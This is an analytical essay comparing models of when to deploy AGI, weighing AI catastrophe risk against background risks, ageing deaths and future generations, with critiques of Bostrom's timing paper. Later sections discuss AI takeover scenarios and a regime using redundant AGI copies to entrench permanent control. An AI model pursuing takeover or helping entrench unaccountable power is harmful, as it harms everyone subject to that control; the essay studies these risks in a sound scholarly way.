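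The same reasoning applies to protections that people can develop without AGI. Stockpiling resilient foods or screening DNA orders lowers the background risk, which makes waiting safer. These measures make AGI safer too, if people use the extra time well.

Suppose an AGI needed twenty years after deployment to build vaccine factories and asteroid defences, whatever year people deployed it. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, this delay would lower humanity's chances of survival by about 2%. But it wouldn't change the best deployment date, because deploying earlier or later wouldn't shorten the delay.

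### Who makes the decision

Humanity has no single decision-maker, and Binder points out that a government usually cares more about its own survival than about humanity's. Many events could destroy a government without ending humanity. If a government thinks it has a 1% chance each year of perishing in a nuclear war, it will use that as its background risk. With g at 0.1, it would deploy AGI once AGI's risk of catastrophe fell to about 9%. If the background risk to humanity as a whole is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until AGI's risk of catastrophe is about 1%.

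Everyone else would bear most of the harm from this choice. Starting from a 10% risk, the government would deploy after about a year, giving humanity a 90.8% chance of avoiding catastrophe instead of the 96.7% chance it would have after waiting 23 years. The government could deploy too early from humanity's point of view even if it were careful and well informed, and agreed with everyone else about how dangerous AGI was.

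Binder concludes from this that publishing a safety technique could increase total risk. Suppose AGI risk is 12%, too high for even the threatened government to accept, and a new technique cuts it to 5%. The government then deploys AGI, although humanity would have been better off waiting until the risk fell to 1%.

But without the new technique, ordinary progress would lower the risk to 9% in about three years, and the government would deploy then, at a higher risk than 5%. So the technique does harm only if something in those three years, such as a treaty or a change of government, would have led to a longer wait.

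Self-interest can also favour waiting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing to superintelligence and putting safety first. If both consider a catastrophe worse than losing the race, each has a level of risk above which pausing is its best choice, even if it doesn't care about the rest of humanity. When the risk exceeds both levels, both countries put safety first. In Binder's terms, a government that fears losing a race as well as a war has even more reason to deploy early, but no sensible government would launch a system it thought would probably destroy it.

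Such restraint could fade as AGI became safer. The risk could fall too low for self-interest to make each country pause, yet still be several times higher than humanity should accept. Governments would then need another reason to wait, such as an agreement that let each check whether the others were complying.

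## Future generations and the cost of delay

If AGI would lead to a much larger and happier civilisation, waiting for safer AGI postpones that civilisation. On the impersonal view, possible future people count as well as those who will exist whatever we do. Delay therefore means losing the good lives people would have lived in the meantime, while extinction means losing every life that would have followed.

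Bostrom compared these two costs in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He planned to cover the impersonal view in his 2026 paper on timing, but set it aside to keep the paper from growing even longer. Häggström finds the newer paper's focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom starts with the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. An advanced civilisation might use the energy of each star to run 10⁴² computer operations a second. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second, each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each lives for a century, a year's delay loses about 10³⁶ lives. Bostrom also gives a figure for biological humans alone. With 10 billion of them around each star, a year's delay loses about 10²¹ lives,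 or more than 10 trillion a second.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although these numbers seem to favour building AGI as fast as possible. Suppose a civilisation that started spreading today would last a billion years, and that humanity has an 80% chance of getting that far. If n is the number of lives per year, the expected number of lives is 0.80 × n × 1 billion. A delay of D years that raises the chance to 81% changes this to 0.81 × n × (1 billion − D), which is larger as long as D is below about 12 million. Bostrom's own figure is that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

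The number of lives per year appears on both sides and cancels out, so it makes no difference whether the stars support simulated people or biological ones. The result depends on a billion years being so much longer than any delay people are considering. Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should simply minimise existential risk. Many writers now use his phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction rather than from delay, according to a wiki entry of the same name.

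The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that two equally good lives are worth twice as much as one, that a life counts equally whenever it is lived, and that people should maximise expected value even when the probabilities are small. Bostrom says people could discount the future somewhat without changing the conclusion. But the discount would have to be extremely small. If each year counted 0.1% less than the one before, a rise from 80% to 81% would be worth a delay of only about 12 years.

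Background risk has the same effect as discounting the future. If nuclear war and pathogens pose a risk of about 0.035% a year, as Toby Ord estimates, the extra percentage point is worth a delay of about 35 years. The figure of millions of years holds only if humanity faces no risk while it waits. On the impersonal view, then, the postponement of future lives gives almost no reason to hurry, and the best date for AGI depends on whether safety improves faster than background risk accumulates.

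### Does progress bring the end closer?

Bostrom's calculation also assumes that starting a year sooner gives a civilisation an extra year. Ord points out in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that this depends on what eventually ends humanity.

Suppose humanity has ten years left, and the quality of life rises by 1 each year, from 1 in the first year to 10 in the last, and would stay at 10 after that. The total is 55. Now suppose a burst of progress makes each improvement arrive a year earlier, so life starts at 2. If humanity still ends on the same date, a second year at 10 replaces the year at 1, and the total rises to 64. If progress also brings the end a year earlier, humanity loses the year at 1 without gaining another at 10, and the total falls to 54.

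A supervolcanic eruption or an asteroid impact would happen on the same date however advanced humanity was. The timing of nuclear war or premature resource depletion depends on progress, because progress made them possible. The case for hurrying is therefore strongest if a natural disaster would otherwise end humanity, but natural disasters are the least likely cause of extinction. Ord accepts that progress could lengthen the future by protecting people from such disasters, but notes that there is little natural extinction risk to remove.

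Ord doesn't conclude that progress is bad. In the example, hurrying gains 9 if the date is fixed and loses 1 if it moves, so it is worthwhile on average if the date has more than a 10% chance of being fixed. He considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress, since life in the distant future might be far better than life now.

Hurrying AGI differs from moving all progress forward. In Ord's example, safety research, laws and international trust all move forward by one year. If only AI advances, the others fall behind, and a disaster may become more likely as well as come sooner. Ord thinks the case for progress may turn out to support speeding up some kinds, such as better institutions, and perhaps delaying others.

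### If the danger never passes

An 80% chance that humanity survives a billion years requires an average existential risk of about 1 in 45 million per century. Ord puts this century's risk at 1 in 6. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects to treating such a large drop in risk as a small improvement. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires an average risk of less than about 2 in a million per century. People today may be able to make this century safer, but they have little control over the risk a million centuries from now.

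Thorstad works out the consequences in *High risk, low reward* (2023) with a simple model. Let each century that humanity survives be worth v, and let r be the chance of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, or as much as four centuries like this one. Halving the risk for this century alone raises that to 4.5v, a gain of half a century's value. If the risk is instead 2% per century, halving it to 1% for this century also gains 0.5v, because more is at stake but the risk falls by less. In this model, a higher estimate of existential risk does not make the same proportional cut in this century's risk more valuable.

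A permanent cut is worth more. If AGI halved the risk to 10% in every century, the expected future would rise from 4v to 9v. Compared with never building AGI, this would be worth a one-off extinction risk of up to 56%, since 0.44 × 9v is about 4v. The acceptable risk is higher if centuries become more valuable as civilisation grows.

| Value of the Nth century | Expected future at 20% risk | Expected future at 10% risk | Highest AGI risk worth taking, compared with never building it |
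|---|---|---|---|
| v | 4v | 9v | 56% |
| N × v | 20v | 90v | 78% |
| N² × v | 180v | 1,710v | 89% |

These limits are high because they come from comparing building AGI with never building it. If AGI carries a 20% risk today, waiting twenty years would be better as long as the wait cut that risk to 18%, even with a background risk of 20% per century.

The limits also depend on the assumption that AGI would halve all existential risk, including any risk from later AI. Suppose instead that it eliminated only the risk from supervolcanoes, asteroids and other natural hazards, which Ord puts at about 0.01% a century. The total risk would fall from 20% to 19.99%, and the expected future would rise from 4v to 4.0025v. Building AGI for that purpose would make sense only if its own risk were below about 0.06%.

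### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has learned to make world-altering technologies but not yet to control them. If humanity gets through it, the risk becomes low and the future could be very long.

The length of this period matters a great deal. *High risk, low reward* illustrates this with the example of someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, they have a 64% chance of surviving, and it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

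The table assumes a 20% risk per century during the time of perils and 0.1% afterwards. The third column gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The last column assumes that a successful AGI would cut the risk to 0.1% at once, which would make the future worth 999v.

| Length of the time of perils without AGI | Expected future without AGI | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth | Highest AGI risk worth taking, compared with never building it |
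|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 641v | 16v | 36% |
| 5 centuries | 330v | 8.3v | 67% |
| 10 centuries | 111v | 2.8v | 89% |
| 50 centuries | 4v | 0.1v | 99.6% |

The case for taking the risk of building AGI is therefore strongest if people have no other way to make the world safe. If they could do so without AGI within two centuries, building a dangerous AGI would put a very valuable future at risk.

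Thorstad doubts that the other ways out would work. He thinks that greater unity between countries might make governments care more about risks to all of humanity, but far too little, because even a world government would represent only twenty times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, and about six times as many as India or China. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from a supervolcano, but a pathogen or a hostile AI could probably reach them too.

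AGI is the usual candidate for ending the danger. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* points out that it could, in principle, deal with many dangers at once, including other AI systems that are malicious. A single AI-run authority might also manage risks that rival governments cannot. Thorstad sets this possibility aside as too large a question for the same paper. His doubts about the alternatives make the time of perils hypothesis depend more on AGI, but they do not show that AGI would end the danger.

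To match the table, AGI would have to cut total risk 200-fold and keep it that low for hundreds of centuries. There are reasons to doubt that it would. It would probably also speed up the invention of new weapons, and intelligence alone may not prevent nuclear war.

Others doubt that an AI this capable is coming soon. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that predictions of very rapid self-improvement rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) finds too little reason to think superintelligence is close enough and useful enough to justify substantial risks in developing it. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which weakens the doubt about timing. An AGI could also end the time of perils without improving itself very rapidly. But progress in AI doesn't show that an AGI could keep the world safe for thousands of years.

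One could argue that even a small chance of success justifies building AGI, because the future at stake is so large. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AGI would cut the risk to 0.1% a century and a 99% chance that it would leave the risk at 20% forever. If AGI carried no risk of its own, the expected value of the future would be about 14v, compared with 4v if AGI were never built. Building it would still be better even if it carried a 71% chance of immediate extinction.

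Many people would take that result as a reason to doubt the arithmetic. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Assadi, describes a world of 100 billion happy, free people living without war or environmental destruction. Intuitively, MacAskill and Assadi find no future good enough to justify giving up this world for a 0.1% chance of reaching that future and a 99.9% chance of extinction. One way to accommodate this intuition is to cap how valuable a future can be, so that even vast numbers of extra lives eventually add very little. Small chances of an enormous future would then no longer outweigh every other consideration.

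### Who would come after humanity?

So far, every extinction has counted as the same loss, but a supervolcano that killed all humans would probably leave many other animals alive. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation at more than 50%, because the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe.

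If both chances are 50%, there is a 25% chance that nobody would replace humanity. If a replacement civilisation would on average be as good as ours, extinction would lose only a quarter of the long-term value that people usually assume. An engineered pandemic that killed only humans would have much the same result.

Unlike a supervolcano, a runaway AI might occupy the Earth and nearby space itself. If what it built had no value and left no room for anyone else, all the value of the future would be lost, which is four times the loss from the supervolcano. An AGI with a 1% chance of such a takeover would have to remove four percentage points of extinction risk from eruptions to make up for it. If the AI civilisation were half as valuable as a human one, the takeover would be twice as bad as the eruption. If it were more than three-quarters as valuable, the takeover would be less bad than the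 eruption.

Any figures for the chance that another species or aliens would replace humanity are guesses. Animals have existed for over 500 million years, and only one species has built a technological civilisation. We also see no aliens, which counts against their settling our part of the universe. However, if the main obstacle to civilisation is the origin of life, life on Earth has already passed it, and another species could still take humanity's place.

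Whether an AI civilisation would have any value depends partly on whether AIs can have experiences. A galaxy of factories run by unconscious machines would contain no happiness, whereas conscious AIs might have lives at least as good as ours. This question came up in a March 2025 debate on the EA Forum, preserved in *Discussion Thread*, whose organisers defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth. By that definition, an AI that killed every human and survived wouldn't have caused extinction. Some participants ignored the definition. An organiser suggested counting a takeover by AI without conscious or morally valuable minds as extinction, but another participant objected that people would have to agree on what is morally valuable before they could agree on what extinction means.

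Someone who expects AI successors to live well may accept a higher risk of losing control of AGI. They would need good evidence for this expectation, because humans could not correct a mistake after losing control.

### When survival could be bad

AGI might also leave humanity alive in a world hardly worth living in, or worse. Forethought describes how a government could use AGI to make its laws permanent. The government would give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, put the police and army under its control, and store copies of the AGI in many places so that nobody could destroy them all. It could reload the original whenever it needed to check that later versions still had the same goal.

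Past tyrannies ended when rulers died, subjects rebelled or foreign armies invaded. An AGI wouldn't die of old age, and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely and filling the government, police and army with copies. Such a regime could also design new citizens who wanted to obey. Two democracies could use the same methods to enforce a treaty against war, so permanence isn't always bad. But these methods depend on aligning the AGI and checking its goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

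The scoring used earlier gives 1 to any future without an existential catastrophe and 0 to the rest, so it leaves out differences in how good the futures without a catastrophe are. Forethought gives the example of a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make all of the future 5% worse by locking in more authoritarian control. The expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it, so minimising existential risk leads to the worse choice.

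A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the same argument, replied that most lasting changes of this kind would leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise possible. If so, these changes would count as existential catastrophes, and minimising existential risk would usually be the right rule. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely futures of middling value are.

If survival could be worse than extinction, the expected value of building AGI could be negative. Suppose AGI has a 70% chance of leading to a good future, worth 1, a 20% chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 10% chance of lasting tyranny or mass suffering, worth −b. The expected value is then 0.7 − 0.1b. This is 0.6 if the bad future is as bad as the good one is good (b = 1), zero if it is seven times as bad, and −0.3 if it is ten times as bad. In the last case, extinction would be better on average than building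 AGI.

In that last case, a technique that made extinction less likely without changing the odds between the good and bad futures would do harm. Preventing tyranny would be far more useful. Moving one percentage point of probability from tyranny to a good future would add 0.11, compared with 0.01 for moving a point from extinction to a good future.

People disagree about b partly because they disagree about ethics. One participant in *Discussion Thread* held that only suffering matters, so extinction itself is not bad. Another warned that the future could be terrible if people treated digital minds as they now treat livestock. A more hopeful participant argued that a civilisation spreading through space could also spread happiness with little extra difficulty, but called the historical record ambiguous. A future without AGI could also contain tyranny and suffering, so the decision to build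 AGI should depend only on how it would change the future.

The possibility of tyranny also means that alignment alone is not enough to make AGI safe. An aligned AGI does what its overseers intend, which is what a dictator needs. Twenty years of alignment research could make extinction less likely while making a permanent dictatorship easier to establish. Forethought therefore recommends using any extra time to distribute control over AGI and to postpone irreversible decisions, for example with treaties that lapse unless governments renew them.

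## The life expectancy of people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from disease and old age. A superintelligence that could cure diseases and reverse ageing might prevent most of these deaths. On the person-affecting view, they are the main harm from delaying AGI, but on the impersonal view they hardly affect the best date for it, because the survival of humanity matters so much more.

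Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody does, only more slowly. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering surgery. Without surgery, the patient might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill the patient at once, or give them many more years in better health. The patient could also wait in case a more skilful surgeon becomes available, just as humanity could wait for safer AGI.

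### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom assumes that, without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left to live. This is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, a little over 30. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

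Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence now would immediately kill everyone. People's life expectancy if they launch is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years if

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general version allows for other death rates and for changes in the quality of life. At a constant yearly death rate m, a person can expect to live another 1/m years. Let m0 and m1 be the death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 the value of a year of life before and after it. Launching is better than never launching if (1 − x) × q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0, which gives

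x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

| Years left after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk, same quality of life | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because it cures many diseases but can't stop ageing. The 97% figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing. Still, 33% is well above Toby Ord's 10% estimate of AI risk.

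The limit applies to the risk of death. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the acceptable risk of misalignment could be even higher.

### How long to wait for safer AGI

These limits compare launching now with never launching. To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share g of the remaining risk each year. The risk then falls continuously at the rate r = −ln(1 − g).

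Suppose the risk has fallen to P. Waiting slightly longer raises the chance of a successful launch at a rate of rP. But people die in the meantime at the rate m0, which lowers their chance of reaching a successful launch at a rate of m0(1 − P). They also get a little more ordinary life while they wait, worth m1 when measured as a share of a full 1/m1-year life. The gains and losses balance when rP + m1 = m0(1 − P), so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

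P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

With 40 years of life left, a person's yearly chance of dying (m0) is 2.5%. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to about 19%. This is almost the same as Binder's rule, but it uses everyone's yearly chance of dying instead of the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a similar rate of safety progress, Binder's rule gave a launch when the risk was about 1%.

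| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Wait if AGI risk is 5% today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

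The 31-year figure is a correction of a misprint that a reader found in the paper by recalculating the table. Häggström is alarmed that the paper sometimes favours an immediate launch at a 95% risk of catastrophe. In this table, that happens only if safety work makes no progress, and with even 1% progress a year, the best wait is three decades.

### Ageing matters far more than eruptions or war

Supervolcanoes and nuclear war hardly affect these dates. The table gives the average deaths per day from several of the dangers in earlier sections, in a world of 8.2 billion people. For each danger, the last column shows how much shorter the 9.4-year wait in Bostrom's model would be if AGI ended it.

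| Cause of death | Average deaths a day | Effect on a 9.4-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causes | 170,000 | Already included |
| Supervolcanoes, if Ord's existential risk means everyone dies | 22 | 3 hours shorter |
| A super-eruption every 17,000 years that kills a tenth of humanity | 130 | 16 hours shorter |
| Nuclear war and pathogens, if Ord's existential risk means everyone dies | 8,000 | 40 days shorter |
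| A 0.6% yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people | 82,000 | 13 months shorter |

The last row is deliberately pessimistic, combining the survey estimate from the resilient foods study with the main famine model's death toll for a war between the United States and Russia. On the person-affecting view, a disaster doesn't have to be existential to matter. Bostrom points out that a big nuclear war or a bad pandemic would be devastating for people alive today even if humanity later recovered. But in every row except the last, ordinary deaths outnumber deaths from disasters by more than 20 to 1.

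Suppose instead that medicine had already cured ageing, so that people died at a rate of only 1 in 1,400 a year, plus Ord's risk from nuclear war and pathogens. If the risk from AGI started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, the best wait would be about 48 years instead of 9. Ageing and disease therefore account for most of the urgency in Bostrom's results, and someone who wants AGI mainly as protection against supervolcanoes can't cite his short waits as support.

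The model probably also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but implies about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now.

This changes the best launch date a lot, because whether to wait or launch depends on how fast people are dying at the time. About 0.76% of people now die each year. At that rate, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, not 19%. If the risk is 20% today and safety progress cuts it by 10% a year, the best wait is about eleven years instead of eight months. The people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, which would shorten the wait somewhat, but it would still be much longer than eight months.

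### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three refinements, one after another. The table shows their effect when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumptions | Wait if AGI risk is 5% today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Add a 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
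| Also make life after AGI twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also give extra years diminishing value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A discount rate of 3% means people care about each future year 3% less than about the year before it. This moves the launch later, because most of the promised 1,400 years are far in the future. At this rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on people caring as much about the thousandth year of their lives as about next year.

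If AGI would make people's lives better, the best launch date is earlier, because waiting means more years of the worse life. The improvement can also reverse the effect of discounting. With a starting risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 11.3 years if the quality of life stays the same. If life after AGI is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 6.7 years, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin sooner.

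However good life after AGI might be, people should accept only a limited amount of risk to reach it sooner. As the value of that life grows without limit, the best risk at launch approaches (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r), where ρ is the discount rate. With 10% safety progress and a 3% discount rate, this is about 34%. If the risk is higher, another year of safety work adds more expected value, by making a good outcome more likely, than death and discounting take away.

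The last refinement assumes that people are more cautious. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom makes the value of a lifespan proportional to its quality-adjusted, discounted length raised to the power 0.74. Doubling that length makes the lifespan only about 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss is not worth taking. This moves the launch later, usually by a year or two in the table.

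Even after these waits, the risk that AGI kills everyone is still high. With all three refinements, the risk at the model's best launch date is about 18% if it starts at 20%, and about 21% if it starts at 50% or 80%.

### A quick approach and a short pause

So far, safety has improved at the same rate every year. Bostrom's later models add the "safety windfall" he expects once AGI exists.

He divides the time into stages. In one set of scenarios, safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk per year before AGI exists. Once it exists, the rate rises to 70% a year for 0.3 years, then falls to 25% for one year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The table gives the best length for a pause between the arrival of AGI and its deployment. The risk in each column is the risk AGI would carry if people could launch it today.

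| Years until AGI exists | Pause if AGI risk is 5% today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Many of the pauses are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, because Bostrom assumes that progress on safety slows at those points. People wait while each month of work makes AGI much safer, then launch when it no longer does. The pause lengths therefore largely reflect his assumptions about how long each stage lasts, which nobody has measured.

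The same reasoning favours reaching AGI sooner and then pausing before deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety work removes only 5% of the risk per year before AGI but 70% per year just afterwards, time is better spent after AGI arrives. If AGI would normally take ten years but people could have it immediately, their best plan would be to take it and pause for 1.3 years, whether the risk today is 20% or 50%. They would then deploy it almost nine years earlier than if they had waited for AGI to arrive on the normal schedule and deployed it at once.

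This plan considerably raises the risk of extinction. In that example, rapid progress after AGI arrives roughly halves the risk, so people who skipped the ten-year approach and paused for 1.3 years would deploy at a risk of about 26%, down from 50%. If they took the ten years and then paused for the same 1.3 years, the risk would be about 16%. The plan therefore adds ten percentage points to the chance of killing everyone in order to save people who would otherwise die during the ten years. Someone who cares about future generations would almost certainly reject it.

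If near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous, the best pause would usually be only modestly shorter. In the five-year scenario, if everyone's death rate doubled when AGI became available, the best pause would fall from 9.4 to 3.6 months with a 20% starting risk and stay at 1.3 years with a 50% starting risk. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Letting safety tests set the date

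Because nobody will know the exact risk when AGI arrives, Bostrom tries a version in which the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that a system fails a test equals its current risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with an 80% risk fails four tests in five, and one with a 20% risk fails one in five. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

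Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward. In the five-year scenario above, it lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, in which AGI already exists and safety improves faster, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15% to 17%, because people wait less time to launch systems that keep passing. Tests are useful only if the people in charge would delay a launch after a failure.

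### The old, the sick and the poor

No single launch date is best for everyone. In the basic model, if the risk is 50% today and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year, someone with 10 years left to live would do best to wait about four months and accept a risk of about 48%. Someone with 60 years left would do best to wait almost thirteen years, until the risk had fallen to about 13%. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

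Some ethical views give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this moves the best date for AGI earlier, because the old and sick can't wait for it to become safer. He also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so their youth is not a reason to wait.

The result changes if a life of about seventy years is complete and living longer adds little. The young would then have much more to lose than the old, and a much longer wait would be best. Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that people see little value in extra years because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which AGI might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.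 That is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would want everyone else to take a large risk so they can live longer.

### Counting only people alive today

Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Bostrom admits this openly, but Häggström regards the admission as a way to disown the conclusions if anyone objects. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for his choice of what to publish first, especially when politicians or AI company executives might act on it.

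When readers made similar complaints, Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view isn't his overall position and that he would not argue it is correct. He said it might be one part of a more plausible view, and he thinks it is useful to work out the implications of each part separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

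One reader replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. This seems right, since governments that spend little on the distant future would still be horrified to learn that nobody would ever have another child. Bostrom's defence also fits his calculations better than it fits some of his wording. The calculations apply only if one accepts certain values, but he calls surgery the appropriate comparison without stating that condition.

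### Long lives for a few

Another reader noticed a footnote that lets the model's risk mean the expected share of people who die, rather than the chance that everyone dies. The reader asked whether it would be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but it passes the same test as a 97% risk of killing everyone, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42.

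Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He pointed to his later models, which include factors such as the diminishing value of extra years. He also suggested that deliberately killing a random group of people might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results were the same.

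The later models don't remove the problem, because launching is still acceptable under them at a risk of around 20%. The distinction between killing and allowing is also less helpful than it looks, because particular people would choose to launch a superintelligence knowing that it might kill everyone else. For anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future, the gamble is worse than the massacre in one respect, since the 3% who survived the massacre could have children and rebuild.

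### Children and the survival of humanity

People alive today care about more than how long they live. Jan Kulveit, who commented on the forum version of the paper, pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom answers that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since a grandmother might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they might want to hurry for hers. He thinks the wish for humanity to continue belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he set aside.

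But the wish to protect future generations can make a large difference even if people are mostly selfish. One reader recalculated the basic model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for this purpose. When the risk started at 20% and safety work cut it by 10% a year, the wait before launch grew from eight months to eleven years. Average life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. People who would give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader tested. This sacrifice is wasted if safety work achieves nothing.

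The wait changes so much because life expectancy is nearly the same over a wide range of launch dates. Launching a few years after the date that maximizes life expectancy shortens each person's expected life only slightly, but it can make humanity much safer. Even someone who accepts most of Bostrom's assumptions and puts only a small value on humanity's survival could therefore favor a much longer wait than the short ones in his tables.

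### Consent

A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, and only the patient dies if it fails. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to support building superintelligence before anyone does it, but he doesn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a permanent ban. He expects that most people would think it absurd to be asked whether they'd accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life.

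Bostrom came closest to an answer in his exchange with Kulveit. He said one can study how different choices would affect people's interests without settling who should choose, as a doctor can explain an operation before the patient decides. He added that the actual decision process will probably not be fully legitimate, so it is useful to know which way to push it.

This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's objection. An average can't show that a young, healthy person has agreed to risk decades of life so that someone else can escape death from old age. Consent matters more because the best date differs so much from person to person.

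### Would AGI bring long life soon?

The calculations assume that medicine will stop ageing as soon as a launch succeeds. In practice, people would have to test and manufacture the treatments. If that took 20 years, about 39% of people would die before the treatments arrived, at the model's death rate. The delay would hardly change the results, as with a similar delay in Binder's model. The highest acceptable risk compared with never launching would fall from 97% to 95%, and an eight-month wait would become a ten-month one.

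Whether the treatments work and who gets them matter much more. If AGI added only 20 years to people's lives, the best wait, with a 20% risk and 10% safety progress a year, would be about eleven years instead of eight months. If only a tenth of people got the 1,400-year lifespan, the average would still be 176 years, and at any risk below 77%, launching would beat never launching, although the other nine-tenths would face that risk without benefiting.

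The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. A reader of Bostrom's paper worried that the people who control a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as success would be good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 49%.

Finally, AGI may not be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom accepts that if doctors found an effective treatment for ageing without it, people could reasonably wait much longer to build AGI. In the five-year scenario, if death rates fell to 1 in 1,400 a year when AGI became available, the best pause with a 50% starting risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Even before a treatment existed, if people were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI, because most of them would expect to live that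 long.

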